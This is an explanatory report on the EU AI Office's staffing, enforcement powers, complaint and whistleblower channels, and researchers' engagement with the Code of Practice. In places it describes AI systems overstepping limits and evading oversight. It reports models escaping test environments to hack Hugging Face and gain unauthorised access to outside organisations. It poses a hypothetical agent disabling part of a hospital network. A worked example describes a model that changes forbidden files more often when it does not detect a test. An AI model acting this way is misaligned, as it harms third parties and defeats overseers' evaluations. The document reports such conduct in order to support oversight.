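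The technology specialists will develop and run model evaluations and help investigate possible breaches. The AI Office welcomed applications from machine-learning engineers and from people who work on interpretability (the study of how models work internally), the security of model weights, forecasting or the social effects of AI. Lawyers needed two years' relevant experience with a master's degree in law, or three with a bachelor's.

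Recruitment has several steps:

1. Candidates register in the database of EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office, and fill in the AI Office's own form.
2. When a post becomes vacant, officials search the forms for the best matches.
3. They may invite those candidates to an interview or to computer-based multiple-choice tests known as CAST. A candidate must pass the tests before starting work.
4. The successful candidate gets a one-year contract in Brussels, which the Commission can extend to a total of six years.

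Candidates must be EU citizens and know two EU languages, one of them thoroughly. They must also comply with rules on conflicts of interest. The EPSO database is always open for registration, so a researcher who missed the September deadline can register before the next call.

Outsiders can also join the AI Office on secondment. A national administration can lend the Commission an employee, known as a seconded national expert, and usually keeps paying their salary. Because the employer has to agree, this suits someone who already works for a regulator or ministry. The July call covered only contract agents, not seconded experts.

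### Pay, nationality and two long vacancies

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025) reported that the Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. These salaries compare well with academic pay, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. The Commission's pay scales are fixed, so it can do little to raise an offer for a particular candidate.

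The citizenship rule excludes researchers from countries such as Britain, the United States and India unless they also have an EU passport. Siddhi Pal of the think tank interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small. András Baneth, a specialist in EU staffing, said there was a political wish for a range of nationalities but doubted that any rule required it. Hiring takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

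The UK's AI Security Institute grew much faster than the AI Office, to about 250 people by August 2025, some 90 of them technical. It could hire people of almost any nationality for many technical roles, pay more than the usual civil service rate, and draw on £100 million of initial funding, over twice the Office's €46.5 million. Because it had all these advantages, it is unclear which mattered most. The Office's pay does not deter everyone, since it did attract researchers from Google and the UK institute. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the UK institute in 2025.

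Two of the Office's most important posts took longest to fill. In June 2024, *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (Agence Europe, 2024) reported that the Office had no head of AI Safety and no scientific adviser. The safety post stayed empty until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*), who had two decades of experience in digital policy.

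Appointing the Lead Scientific Adviser took even longer. According to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*, the Commission first looked among its own staff. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, objected that few officials would have the right credentials and that a weak appointment would make it harder to recruit other scientists. Applications closed in December 2024. Euronews reported that the post was still empty the following May, despite dozens of applicants.

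By August 2026, more than two years after it set up the Office, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate as Lead Scientific Advisor. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, his research includes verification, the use of mathematical methods to check that a system behaves as it should. The Commission had chosen an outside scientist, as Petropoulos and Reddel wanted, but he arrived only as enforcement began. By then the Office had helped produce the Code, published guidelines and commissioned its evaluation tools without a lead scientist.

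### How many people work there

Published staff numbers seem to contradict one another mainly because some cover the whole Office and others only one or two units. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports figures that Executive Vice-President Virkkunen gave the European Parliament. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts only the unit that evaluates models.

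| Date | People | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 140 | Planned total, with about 80 still to recruit (Euronews) |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | The whole Office (Transformer) |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | The whole Office (Pisonero Hernández) |
| 2026, before August | Over 40 | AI Safety (Pisonero Hernández) |
| July 2026 | 145 | The whole Office |
| Late July 2026 | 36 | The unit that evaluates models (Stan) |
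| Around 1 August 2026 | 71 | AI Safety and Regulation and Compliance together (Politis) |
| During 2027 | About 40 | Planned extra posts in those two units (European Commission) |

Most of these figures are consistent. If 36 people worked in AI Safety in late July, about 35 worked in Regulation and Compliance. The 36 is harder to reconcile with Virkkunen's "over 40". The unit may have shrunk, or Virkkunen may have included people, such as trainees, whom the later count left out.

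The Office grew more slowly than it intended. In autumn 2025 it planned to hire 35 more people by the end of the year, for a total of about 160, but it had only 145 the following July.

If the Commission fills all 40 new posts and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that they needed at least 200. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), published by the Czech website AI Founders, reports that eight think tanks asked in September 2026 for 160 enforcement staff by 2030.

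## Information requests, complaints and whistleblower reports

The roughly 70 people in the AI Office's two enforcement units cannot monitor every model, so they depend on information from others. Providers have to answer the Office's formal questions. Complainants give their names, accuse a company of a breach and get a few procedural rights in return. Informants work with a company, know things that outsiders don't, and often want to stay anonymous. Each group has different rules, and many people who have something to report about a model don't belong to any of them.

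### From a dialogue to a fine

Before August 2026, the Office dealt with providers informally. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents some of them in the EU, called its approach "very cooperative". The Office may still hold a structured dialogue with a company before using its formal powers, but does not have to.

The first formal step is usually a request for information from the provider, so most cases begin with the company's own account of itself. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documentation that a provider must keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers can reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write. Lawfare's *How Much Power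 Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because officials cannot tell whether a provider is meeting its duties without reliable information.

If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model. The enforcement regulation of July 2026 requires the Commission to specify what access it wants and by when. It may also set minimum technical requirements, so that a company cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of test runs. Evaluators may get access not only to the weights and source code but also to the system's state, which they could inspect and modify while interacting with the model. This allows tests that are impossible from the outside.

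The regulation also sets out how the European Commission selects independent experts for these evaluations. The Commission can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. Otherwise it normally publishes a call for expressions of interest, to which interested researchers can respond. It may keep a list of suitable applicants and choose from it later without a new competition. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

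The Commission can then require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under *Article 93*, the Office may hold another structured dialogue before the Commission requires any of these measures. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A company can end a case this way without a fine, and outsiders have no formal say in whether its commitments are good enough.

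### Fines and the right to be heard

The Commission opens formal proceedings to impose a fine, but it doesn't need to do so before it requests information, evaluates a model or demands changes. A company can therefore be under close scrutiny for months before any formal investigation exists. The regulation provides for interim measures only before proceedings open, so the Commission appears to give up its quickest tool when it opens a case. It could still restrict or recall the model under Article 93.

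According to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, fails to answer a request properly, ignores a required measure, or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million. For any provider with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which could ruin a small one. When the Commission sets the amount, it must take into account any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice.

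Before deciding, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond in writing and can ask for more time if it gives reasons. It can also get access to the Commission's file, but only after the findings are sent. The provider receives the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom it names in advance can normally read the other documents in full, but must not show them to the provider. Neither the provider nor these outside advisers can see internal documents of the Commission, the Scientific Panel or the Advisory Forum.

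A provider can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case by a decision. It can later reverse that decision, for example if the provider gave it misleading information.

Evidence that surfaces several years after a model's release can still matter, because the Commission has five years to impose a fine. The period starts on the day the conduct took place or, if it continued, the day it stopped. Any investigative step restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten, not counting time spent in court. If a breach ended in March 2027 and the Commission requested documents in March 2030, it would have until March 2035 to impose a fine.

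### The requests of 24 August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers began. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Only 22 companies had signed at least one chapter of the Code by September, so the Office was also questioning companies that had not signed.

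Mätzler notes that the document, which the Office titled "Simple request for information", was harder to answer than its title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. In speeches quoted by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Executive Vice-President Virkkunen described questions on three subjects: security, external evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) says the Office reportedly asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind how they test for cybersecurity risks and what stops a model from taking actions nobody approved.

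To judge a provider's answer to the question on external evaluation, officials need a view of what makes an evaluator qualified and independent, which was the subject of their July workshop. An expert's argument there could therefore affect enforcement by influencing how the Office interprets the answer, even though the expert never sees it.

### The models that escaped

The first individual cases concern two incidents from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news article (高, 2026), reports that Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post.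 Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, wanted the Office to use its powers more actively.

The Commission soon took a sharper tone. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it was "high time" for these providers to get their models under control. He added that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

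Both companies had voluntarily handed over some documents. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests in October, Constantin writes, citing Euronews. In November Uuk relayed a report that the Commission had asked both companies for more details. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the response of the Commission's spokesperson, who said it had only sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". By 6 December the Commission had reached the second step, the request for information, and earlier press reports of an "investigation" describe this stage.

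Whether it can go as far as a fine is legally disputed. Constantin reports that both incidents happened during tests, and that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption therefore covers them.

The exemption applies only to testing a model that is not yet on the market. The companies would find it hard to rely on the exemption if the escaped agents ran on a model already available in the EU, but they have a much better argument if the model was unreleased. Even then, the Commission may be able to rely on its guidelines, which treat a model as the same model whatever its developer does to it after the main training run. On that reading, an unreleased version of a released model could still fall under the Act, though a court need not agree. Cornelißen reports that the Commission would not tell journalists which versions were available in the EU.

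The Commission could also avoid part of the dispute. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission might argue, for example, that a company that saw its agents break out of a test should have reconsidered the risks of the related models it was already selling. The Commission would then have to show a fault in how the company assessed those models, and the escape would be evidence.

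### Two complaint channels

The Office has two channels for people who want to complain openly about a company. The European Commission's general Complaint Tool covers AI systems, based on Article 85 of the Act. Its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July, covers the models themselves, based on Article 89(2).

| | General Complaint Tool | Downstream provider channel |
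|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Any person or organisation | Providers of an AI system built on a general-purpose AI model |
| About what | AI systems that the Office supervises | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by providers of models |
| Form | Online form with the country of the incident and a detailed description | Signed form sent by email, with reasons, evidence where possible, and an explanation of why the sender qualifies |
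| Name | Required | Required |
| Answer | A reference number, and a notice if the complaint is outside the Office's remit | The same, plus a chance to comment before the Commission closes proceedings that the complaint started |

Users can report through the general tool, for instance, that a model developer's own chatbot does not tell people they are talking to a machine. The tool also covers AI systems inside the largest platforms and search engines, such as Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Google Search. If a national authority is responsible instead, the Office may forward the complaint with the sender's consent. Complaints about these systems can lead to inspections and periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, because the Digital Omnibus gave the Office the power to impose them, according to PPC Land.

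A complaint about a model must identify a contact point at the provider, the relevant facts, the provisions concerned and the reasons for suspecting a breach, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89*. Complaints through either channel can be in any official EU language. Neither channel guarantees a decision on the substance or has a deadline for one. Complainants have a right to comment before a case closes only if the Commission has opened proceedings, so they have no such right if officials read a complaint and take no action.

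The Office promises to treat complaints confidentially, but the accused company may still see them. PPC Land read the privacy statement for the downstream channel and found that the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after it closes a file. The accused company can get access to the file to defend itself. The enforcement regulation limits this access, which begins only with the preliminary findings and does not let the company's own staff see everything. But people who volunteer documents are taken to agree to such access, and the Commission may treat their information as non-confidential if, when asked, they fail to mark what is confidential and explain why. A small firm should therefore also send a version of its evidence with the sensitive parts removed.

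### Who has no complaint to make

The general tool excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, and only downstream providers can use the other channel. Citizens, researchers, campaign groups and organisations that a model has attacked therefore cannot, as such, formally complain about a model provider's documentation, copyright policy, training summaries, safety evaluations, incident reports or cybersecurity. Hugging Face could complain as a downstream provider if it offers an AI system built on a general-purpose model, but being hacked does not give it the right to complain.

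This exclusion is less obvious in the Act than on the Commission's web page. Article 85 lets anyone complain about an infringement of "this Regulation", without excepting any article, and the European Commission's *Recital 170* page is equally general. But both direct complaints to the "relevant market surveillance authority", meaning the bodies that police AI systems. The Commission supervises models under separate articles, one of which gives only downstream providers the right to complain. The Commission's reading is therefore more natural, though a campaign group could ask the European Ombudsman to look at how the Commission handles complaints it turns away.

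The right to complain as a downstream provider may extend to many kinds of organisation. The Act counts someone as a provider even if they offer their system free of charge, so a university that releases a free tool built on a language model might qualify. Article 89(2) does not explicitly require complainants to use the model they complain about. On a literal reading, a company that builds on one provider's model could report a different provider, with much less fear of losing access to the model it relies on. It could also report a safety breach that did not harm it. The Office could reject such complaints as an abuse of the channel, or read the article more narrowly. For a researcher with good evidence of a breach, finding a downstream provider willing to file a formal complaint is still the most promising way to get one made.

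Anyone can also write to the Office informally. Officials may monitor providers on their own initiative, so an informal letter can lead to a request for information, just as a complaint can. However, the sender gets no reference number, no promise of a reply and no right to comment before the case closes.

### Open letters

Groups with no complaint to file have turned to public pressure. In November 2026, The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, wrote to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they wanted the Commission to follow up its information requests with all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

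The letter's signatories also want the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare about themselves, for example on compute use and evaluation results, because the hardest duties depend on those declarations. They identify the weakness of information requests well. They are also asking for money and staff, which may be why they wrote to national leaders and not to the AI Office, which cannot set its own budget.

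The effect of such letters is hard to judge. The Commission had sent its October requests before this letter appeared. Reports of formal proceedings followed the letter within weeks, but the Office was already working on the cases. A letter can make inaction more embarrassing for the Commission's leadership, but it helps the officials on a case only if it contains evidence, and nobody has to answer it.

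### Reporting from inside a company

The Whistleblower Tool is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of a general-purpose AI model or of an AI system the Office supervises. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can all use it. The Office launched the tool in November 2025, before it could enforce the rules on models. Unlike the general Complaint Tool, the Whistleblower Tool accepts reports about a provider's duties for its models.

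Whistleblowers can report anonymously, write in any EU language and attach documents. The European Commission gives them access to a secure inbox, where they can answer officials' follow-up questions and check on the report's progress without giving a name. This makes an anonymous report much more useful than an unsigned letter, because officials often need to ask where a document came from or what an internal term means.

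The whistleblower tool also has deadlines, even for anonymous reports, while the complaint channels have none. The Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It reports back on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

The technology cannot remove every clue to a whistleblower's identity. If only four people received a memo, for example, sending it to Brussels narrows the search to those four. The enforcement regulation has no special rule for whistleblowers' documents, so a leaked memo could end up in the file that the company's outside lawyers read. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold or redact a document if the harm to the person who supplied it would outweigh the defence's need to see it. Whistleblowers can also use the secure inbox to say which details would identify them,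 or to describe a document instead of sending it, so that officials can demand it from the company.

Legal protection is separate from anonymity. The EU's Whistleblower Directive forbids employers to retaliate against someone who makes a protected report, for example by dismissing or demoting them. Pingen explains that the Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches only since 2 August 2026. Before then, whistleblowers had legal protection only if the matter also fell under another area of EU law, such as product safety, consumer protection or privacy. Otherwise, they relied on the Office's confidentiality. The Directive works through member states' national laws, so an engineer in Paris can invoke French law, but one in San Francisco with an American contract may be able to use the tool but have no EU protection from being fired.

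### Four cases

An academic might repeat a test from a provider's safety report and find that the model helps with cyberattacks far more than the report states. The academic can't use the general tool, because this would be a matter for Article 55, and is not a downstream provider. The whistleblower tool is available only if the academic has a professional connection to the company, such as a contract to test the model. Without that connection, it is best to send the AI Office the repeated test and a list of records to request, such as the logs of the original evaluation. If the company then repeats the false claim in its formal reply, it can be fined for that reply. The academic can also approach a member of the Scientific Panel, which can issue a qualified alert if the risk is serious enough.

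A start-up that makes software for doctors' notes, for example, could file a complaint if its model provider refuses to say what the model cannot do reliably. Article 53 entitles downstream providers to this kind of information, and the start-up can attach the emails as evidence. It should first check that the model does not fall under the open-source exemption. If the model was on the market before 2 August 2025, the start-up may also have to wait, because the Commission's enforcement powers over such models start only in August 2027, as PPC Land notes.

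The start-up also has to decide whether complaining is worth the risk. It must give its name, and even a redacted complaint about a particular refusal would probably reveal who wrote it. The enforcement regulation does not stop the provider from raising its prices afterwards. Since the Commission has no deadline for acting, the start-up may need another supplier long before it gets an answer. A trade association might help by collecting similar refusals from several firms, so that no company has to file alone.

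The whistleblower tool is meant for cases like that of a contractor at a large laboratory who sees an AI agent disable part of a hospital's computer network during a test, and learns that managers have decided not to tell the AI Office. The contractor can report anonymously, and the Directive protects against retaliation if EU law covers the contract. The report should include when the incident happened, which model was involved, what damage it caused and who knew about it. These details help officials decide whether it was a serious incident under the Act, and so whether the provider had to report it. The company might invoke the research exemption here too, so the contractor should mention whether the same model was already available to customers. A near miss with no damage would probably not count as a serious incident, but it could still show that the company's risk assessment was poor.

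In the last case, a novelist finds her books in a dataset that a provider used for training. The provider's copyright policy and training summary both fall under Article 53, so she cannot file a formal complaint about either. She can write to the Office, preferably together with other authors, and point out what is missing from the summary. If the provider signed the copyright chapter of the Code, it has also committed to naming a contact point and accepting complaints from rightsholders. Meta and xAI did not sign that chapter.

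The AI Act leaves copyright law unchanged, so she can sue the company in a national court if she thinks it copied her books unlawfully. The training summary may help her lawyers show which sources the company used, although it need not list individual books. The Commission could fine the company for a poor policy or summary, but the fine would not compensate her.

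## What technical researchers should weigh before engaging

Technical researchers can spend weeks working on the AI Office's rules without changing anything. Several people who commented on the Code of Practice have described the work publicly, and their accounts help show when the effort makes sense. AI Office staff appear to have published no comparable accounts.

### What participants say about the work

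Brundage, who had worked on AI policy at OpenAI, gave one of the more favourable accounts in his January 2025 *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. He found the second draft more specific and coherent than the first, and took this as a sign that the feedback process was "working reasonably well". He also called the schedule "insane", blamed the European Parliament for starting so late, and said he had not had time to consult a lawyer about his own comments.

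In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk given a month after the final text appeared, Campos (2025) described ten months of intense drafting and judged the result a major success. Campos founded SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management and later won part of the Office's contract on CBRN risks. Bryson (2025), a computer scientist who studies AI governance, was more critical of the third draft. In *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, she first wrote that it "isn't that bad (mostly)", but later added that at its worst it smuggled misreadings into the AI Act.

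Without a count of the hours participants spent, the time commitment can only be guessed. The second draft of the Code of Practice had 66 pages and the safety part of the third had 61, so reading was a large share of the work. If reading, meetings and writing took three working days a round, a participant who followed all three rounds spent nine working days. Someone who commented on a single measure needed far less time.

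The commenters also disagreed about how often the Code should change. Brundage asked the Office to update it every quarter and give companies one quarter to catch up. Bryson wanted the text to mention stability, because businesses and families need to plan ahead. Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, welcomed regular updates in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, because companies could deal with present risks instead of predicting the technology years ahead. The Office promised a review at least every two years, which is closer to Bryson's preference than to Brundage's. When experts contradict one another, officials can follow whichever advice suits them. A researcher who knows that colleagues disagree can help by saying what evidence would settle the question.

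### Before, during or after drafting

Before a draft exists, researchers can affect its structure, but they have to guess which questions it will raise. Hugging Face objected to the list of systemic risks in the first draft and again in the third, fearing that it would shut out small developers and researchers. The chairs shortened the list but kept its most demanding entries. They had started from a list proposed by the AI Office, so an earlier objection, in the 2024 questionnaire, might have had a better chance.

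Once a draft is out, commenters can point to an exact measure, but they can also waste effort on passages the chairs haven't finished. Brundage noticed that much of what was missing from each version needed more of the chairs' time, not more feedback. It makes more sense to comment on a finished passage that is wrong, or to defend one that is right. According to Campos, whistleblower protection was in the first three drafts but disappeared from the final text, after the last survey had closed. He suspected pressure from a large company, though he mentioned that the EU has a separate law on whistleblowing. People who liked the clause in March 2025 may have assumed it was safe and commented on something else.

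*Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase*, from the American think tank CSIS, warned in early 2025 that people outside Europe had stopped paying attention while "the real fight" was over the Code. That was good advice then, but most of the open questions now concern how the Office interprets the text it has adopted. For example, Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Signatory Taskforce discussed at its third meeting having providers forecast when future systems will pass the highest tier of systemic risk.

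Campos made the most optimistic case for engaging after adoption. Before the Code, a safety researcher had to persuade a laboratory to use a new method, which rarely worked if the method required extra money or effort. Now signatories have to keep up with the state of the art, so he thought the Office might ask them to adopt a good method within 8 to 12 months of learning about it. Sixteen months later, the Office does not appear to have publicly required any new method, but it has had enforcement powers for only four of those months. It can notice new work quickly. Its November call on embedded evaluations cited the AI Evaluator Forum's letter and GovAI's paper about ten weeks after they appeared.

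### Turning a concern into a usable comment

The feedback form for the first draft, which COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) reproduces, limited answers to 2,000 characters, or roughly 300 words. It asked which measures respondents would add and which topics needed more detail. A respondent who uses that space for a general worry instead of a proposal leaves the drafters to work out what to change.

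Brundage used the space well when he criticised an indicator under Measure 10.4 of the second draft. Under that indicator, a company testing for the highest risks was expected to spend at least 75% as much engineering time drawing out a model's abilities as it spent on its largest non-safety project. He pointed out that this project might be the training of the next flagship model, with hundreds of people on it. If 400 engineers worked on that project, the company would need the equivalent of 300 for the tests. He recommended scrapping the indicator. The third draft had no indicators at all, but the industry had attacked them too, so the change can't be credited to him.

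Bryson commented on the third draft of the Code by page and paragraph. For instance, she asked the chairs to say that the Code helps a company "indicate" compliance rather than "demonstrate" it, because following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. A drafter can accept or reject such a change in a minute. Elsewhere she complained that a passage was "way too long", which is much less useful to a drafter.

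Participants in two working groups put their comments online as *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. They care about people who use assistive technology, a subject the chairs could easily have overlooked. One of their requests was to add "granular performance reporting on how GPAI systems interact with adaptive technologies and interfaces". To act on this, the chairs would have had to choose the technologies, decide what to measure and find out whether there was a problem. A usable version, with invented figures, might read:

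> In Measure I.1.1, on information for downstream providers, we propose adding "the share of the model's answers that a screen reader can read out in full, based on a public set of at least 200 prompts". We tested three models on 200 everyday questions. Screen readers handled over 90% of plain-text answers but fewer than 65% of answers with tables or formulas. The test takes one engineer a day, and we attach the code. If the list is already too long, a sentence on known problems with screen readers would still help.

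This version specifies where the words go, why they are needed and what burden they would add, and its last sentence proposes a smaller change in case the chairs refuse. It also addresses the objection that accessibility depends on the app and not the model. The model matters if the same screen reader works well with one model's answers and badly with another's.

Small errors also take up officials' attention. The same participants placed a request about evaluating models with systemic risk under Article 54, which covers providers' representatives in the EU, instead of Article 55, which covers evaluation. An official can work out what they meant, but may have hundreds of other comments to read.

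Some evidence takes more than 300 words to present. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the third draft's safety measures with what leading companies already do or have promised to do. This is useful when a company calls a measure unworkable, because officials can check whether a competitor already does it. The work took eight co-authors, including Campos, and gave them a research publication.

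### Alone, in a coalition or through someone else

One of the three texts in the Office's November call came from a single organisation, Apollo Research, so researchers evidently don't need a coalition to get officials' attention. Coalitions are better suited to broad demands, which carry more weight when many people back them. The AI Evaluator Forum, for example, wants every frontier company to let outsiders examine its training, safeguards and any serious incidents. But a hundred people will rarely agree on a threshold or a test procedure, so a team with a precise proposal is usually better off publishing it alone and letting a coalition refer to it.

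Writing to a member of the Scientific Panel costs little more than an email and suits a finding about a particular risk.

National authorities had practically no influence on the first Code, because none was operating in time and governments struggled to keep up with the schedule. They are more useful to researchers now that national representatives vote on implementing acts and the AI Board monitors how the Code is working. A researcher in Lisbon with a comment on a draft regulation could reasonably start with the Portuguese authority, but going through a ministry to propose a new test method mostly adds a step.

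Researchers can also ask to meet whoever is writing the text. The chairs of the first Code could meet anyone who asked, and one of them published a record of his meetings. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* includes a talk at a copyright conference in Munich on 8 November 2024, six days before the first draft came out. If the Office appoints independent drafters again, their public talks will be an easy way to reach them.

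### Track record, residence and money

*The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2025 forum post urging safety researchers to answer the guidelines consultation, told readers that they needed relevant expertise, not citizenship. One reader suggested that an EU citizen's "vote" might count for a little more, but a consultation isn't a vote. Most of the Code's chairs held posts at institutions outside the EU. Citizenship matters mainly for jobs at the Office and for most seats on the panel.

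A track record matters, at least for workshops. A new group without one can join an established team. It can also publish a short proposal before applying, since the Office's latest call favours people who have published proposals.

Whether to take money from providers is the hardest of these questions. Campos, whose organisation helped the technology company G42 write its risk framework, said that evaluators have very little bargaining power because a laboratory can stop working with one that is too critical, and that many therefore ask for little. He expected the Code to reduce this imbalance but not end it.

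People who have contracts with model providers can still answer consultations, but they should say who pays them. They generally can't sit on the Scientific Panel. Researchers who hope to evaluate a model for the Commission should also be cautious about taking even a small testing contract from a provider. Officials look back at least twelve months when they judge an expert's independence, so a contract worth a few thousand euros could rule a researcher out.

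### What confidentiality rules out

People who submit comments can usually publish them too, which lets readers correct mistakes. Bryson called the third draft's copyright section "excellent practice", though she said she was no expert. After a reader on LinkedIn told her the section was a disaster, she added a link to the rightsholders' joint statement against it.

Roles closer to the decisions require more secrecy. The Code's chairs must not reveal details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees in writing. Panel members must keep what they learn confidential, and contractors build tests that stay private. A researcher who needs publications should therefore publish the main result before accepting such a role. Keeping some test questions private, as the contractors do, is also sensible.

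Evaluators who work inside companies need to settle whether they may publish their findings before they start work. Brundage thought it mattered more that outside assessors be allowed to publish their findings themselves than that companies include the assessors' reports in their own. The European Commission has now asked experts about publication rights for its January workshop.

### The case for staying out

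A researcher might decline to take part for several reasons, which together make a serious argument. One comment almost never changes a rule. Large companies and officials settle the important points, so outsiders mainly make the process look respectable. The rules may not affect the companies that matter. And the researcher would do more for safety by spending the same hours on research.

Most comments are unlikely to change the rules. Hugging Face repeated its main objection over two drafts without getting its way. The odds are much better at a small expert workshop, and they also depend on how many others are making the same point. In a 2025 forum post, one person wrote that alignment and interpretability researchers were missing from the debate. Someone from a safety organisation replied that safety was, if anything, well represented in the EU, and that interpretability methods weren't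 yet good enough to make mandatory. If that's right, another general plea for safety adds very little, but a new measurement may still add something.

The worry about legitimacy is harder to answer. Bryson reported a fear that the Code was a "Trojan Horse" that let amateurs, many of whom technology companies had paid at some point, bypass the EU's proper procedures. Participants do lend their names to a process. *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that took part, describes the Code as developed with the help of nearly 1,000 stakeholders, a number that includes people whose comments the chairs rejected.

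Still, the outcome was not entirely settled in advance, since the chairs reversed their position on external evaluation between the second and third drafts. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) acknowledged the controversy but still judged the Code valuable for other countries working out how to govern AI. Participants can limit the downside by publishing what they asked for and which requests weren't met. If they can't publish this and the organisers will list them as supporters, it is better to stay out.

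The rules appear to have a real but uneven effect on companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Code, although one reader of the forum post had predicted that strict regulation would drive the leading companies out of Europe. Campos was surprised by how much more priority companies gave the Code than any voluntary commitment. But he expected the worst companies to do as little as they could, and thought the EU alone would struggle to change that.

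The strongest argument against engaging is the time it takes, especially for someone finishing a doctorate, because two weeks of commenting on drafts produces nothing that a hiring committee will read. This argument is much weaker when the research already exists and the policy work only requires explaining it. A reasonable rule is to engage when a finished result answers a question officials are asking now and can be presented within a week. Without such a result, most technical researchers will do more good by continuing their research.

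### A worked example: models that notice a test

Suppose that in early December 2026 a team of four, three in Toronto and one in Utrecht, has evidence that a widely available model behaves differently when it detects a test. The team gave the model 1,000 office tasks with instructions to leave certain files alone. Some details, such as an obviously fictional company name, suggested a test. In a second set of 1,000 runs, the team replaced those details with realistic ones. The model changed the forbidden files in 2% of the first set and 9% of the second, a difference of 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 5 to 9). In a third set, the team reworded the tasks but kept the signs of a test, and the rate stayed at 2%, so new wording alone doesn't explain the result.

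This matters to the Office because providers use test results to argue that a model is safe. Campos warned that such awareness could "drastically undermine the value of evaluations". Here, anyone relying on the first test would underestimate the problem more than fourfold.

| When | Who receives it | What the team sends |
|---|---|---|
| At once | AI Office, for the January workshop | A two-page proposal on comparing tests with real use |
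| Mid-December 2026 | The model's provider | The draft paper, with two weeks to report errors |
| Early January 2027 | The public | The paper, the code and half of the tasks |
| The same week | A panel member who works on evaluations or loss of control | A one-page summary and an idea for a project |
| The same week | The AI Safety unit | One question for its next request for information |
| By the end of March 2027 | AI Office, for the review of the Code | Wording for two changes |

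The team should start with the workshop and check the closing date before doing anything else, because the window may be as short as it was in July. The proposal should answer the European Commission's question about what access embedded evaluators need, and it doesn't have to name the model. The finding suggests an answer: "Evaluators should be able to compare a model's behaviour in tests with a random sample of internal deployment logs." This access matters because people inside the company can look at real use, which outsiders can only imitate.

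The team publishes before the workshop so that other participants can check the result and cite it. A dated paper also protects the team's claim to the idea, since officials may drop the team's name when they merge the proposals.

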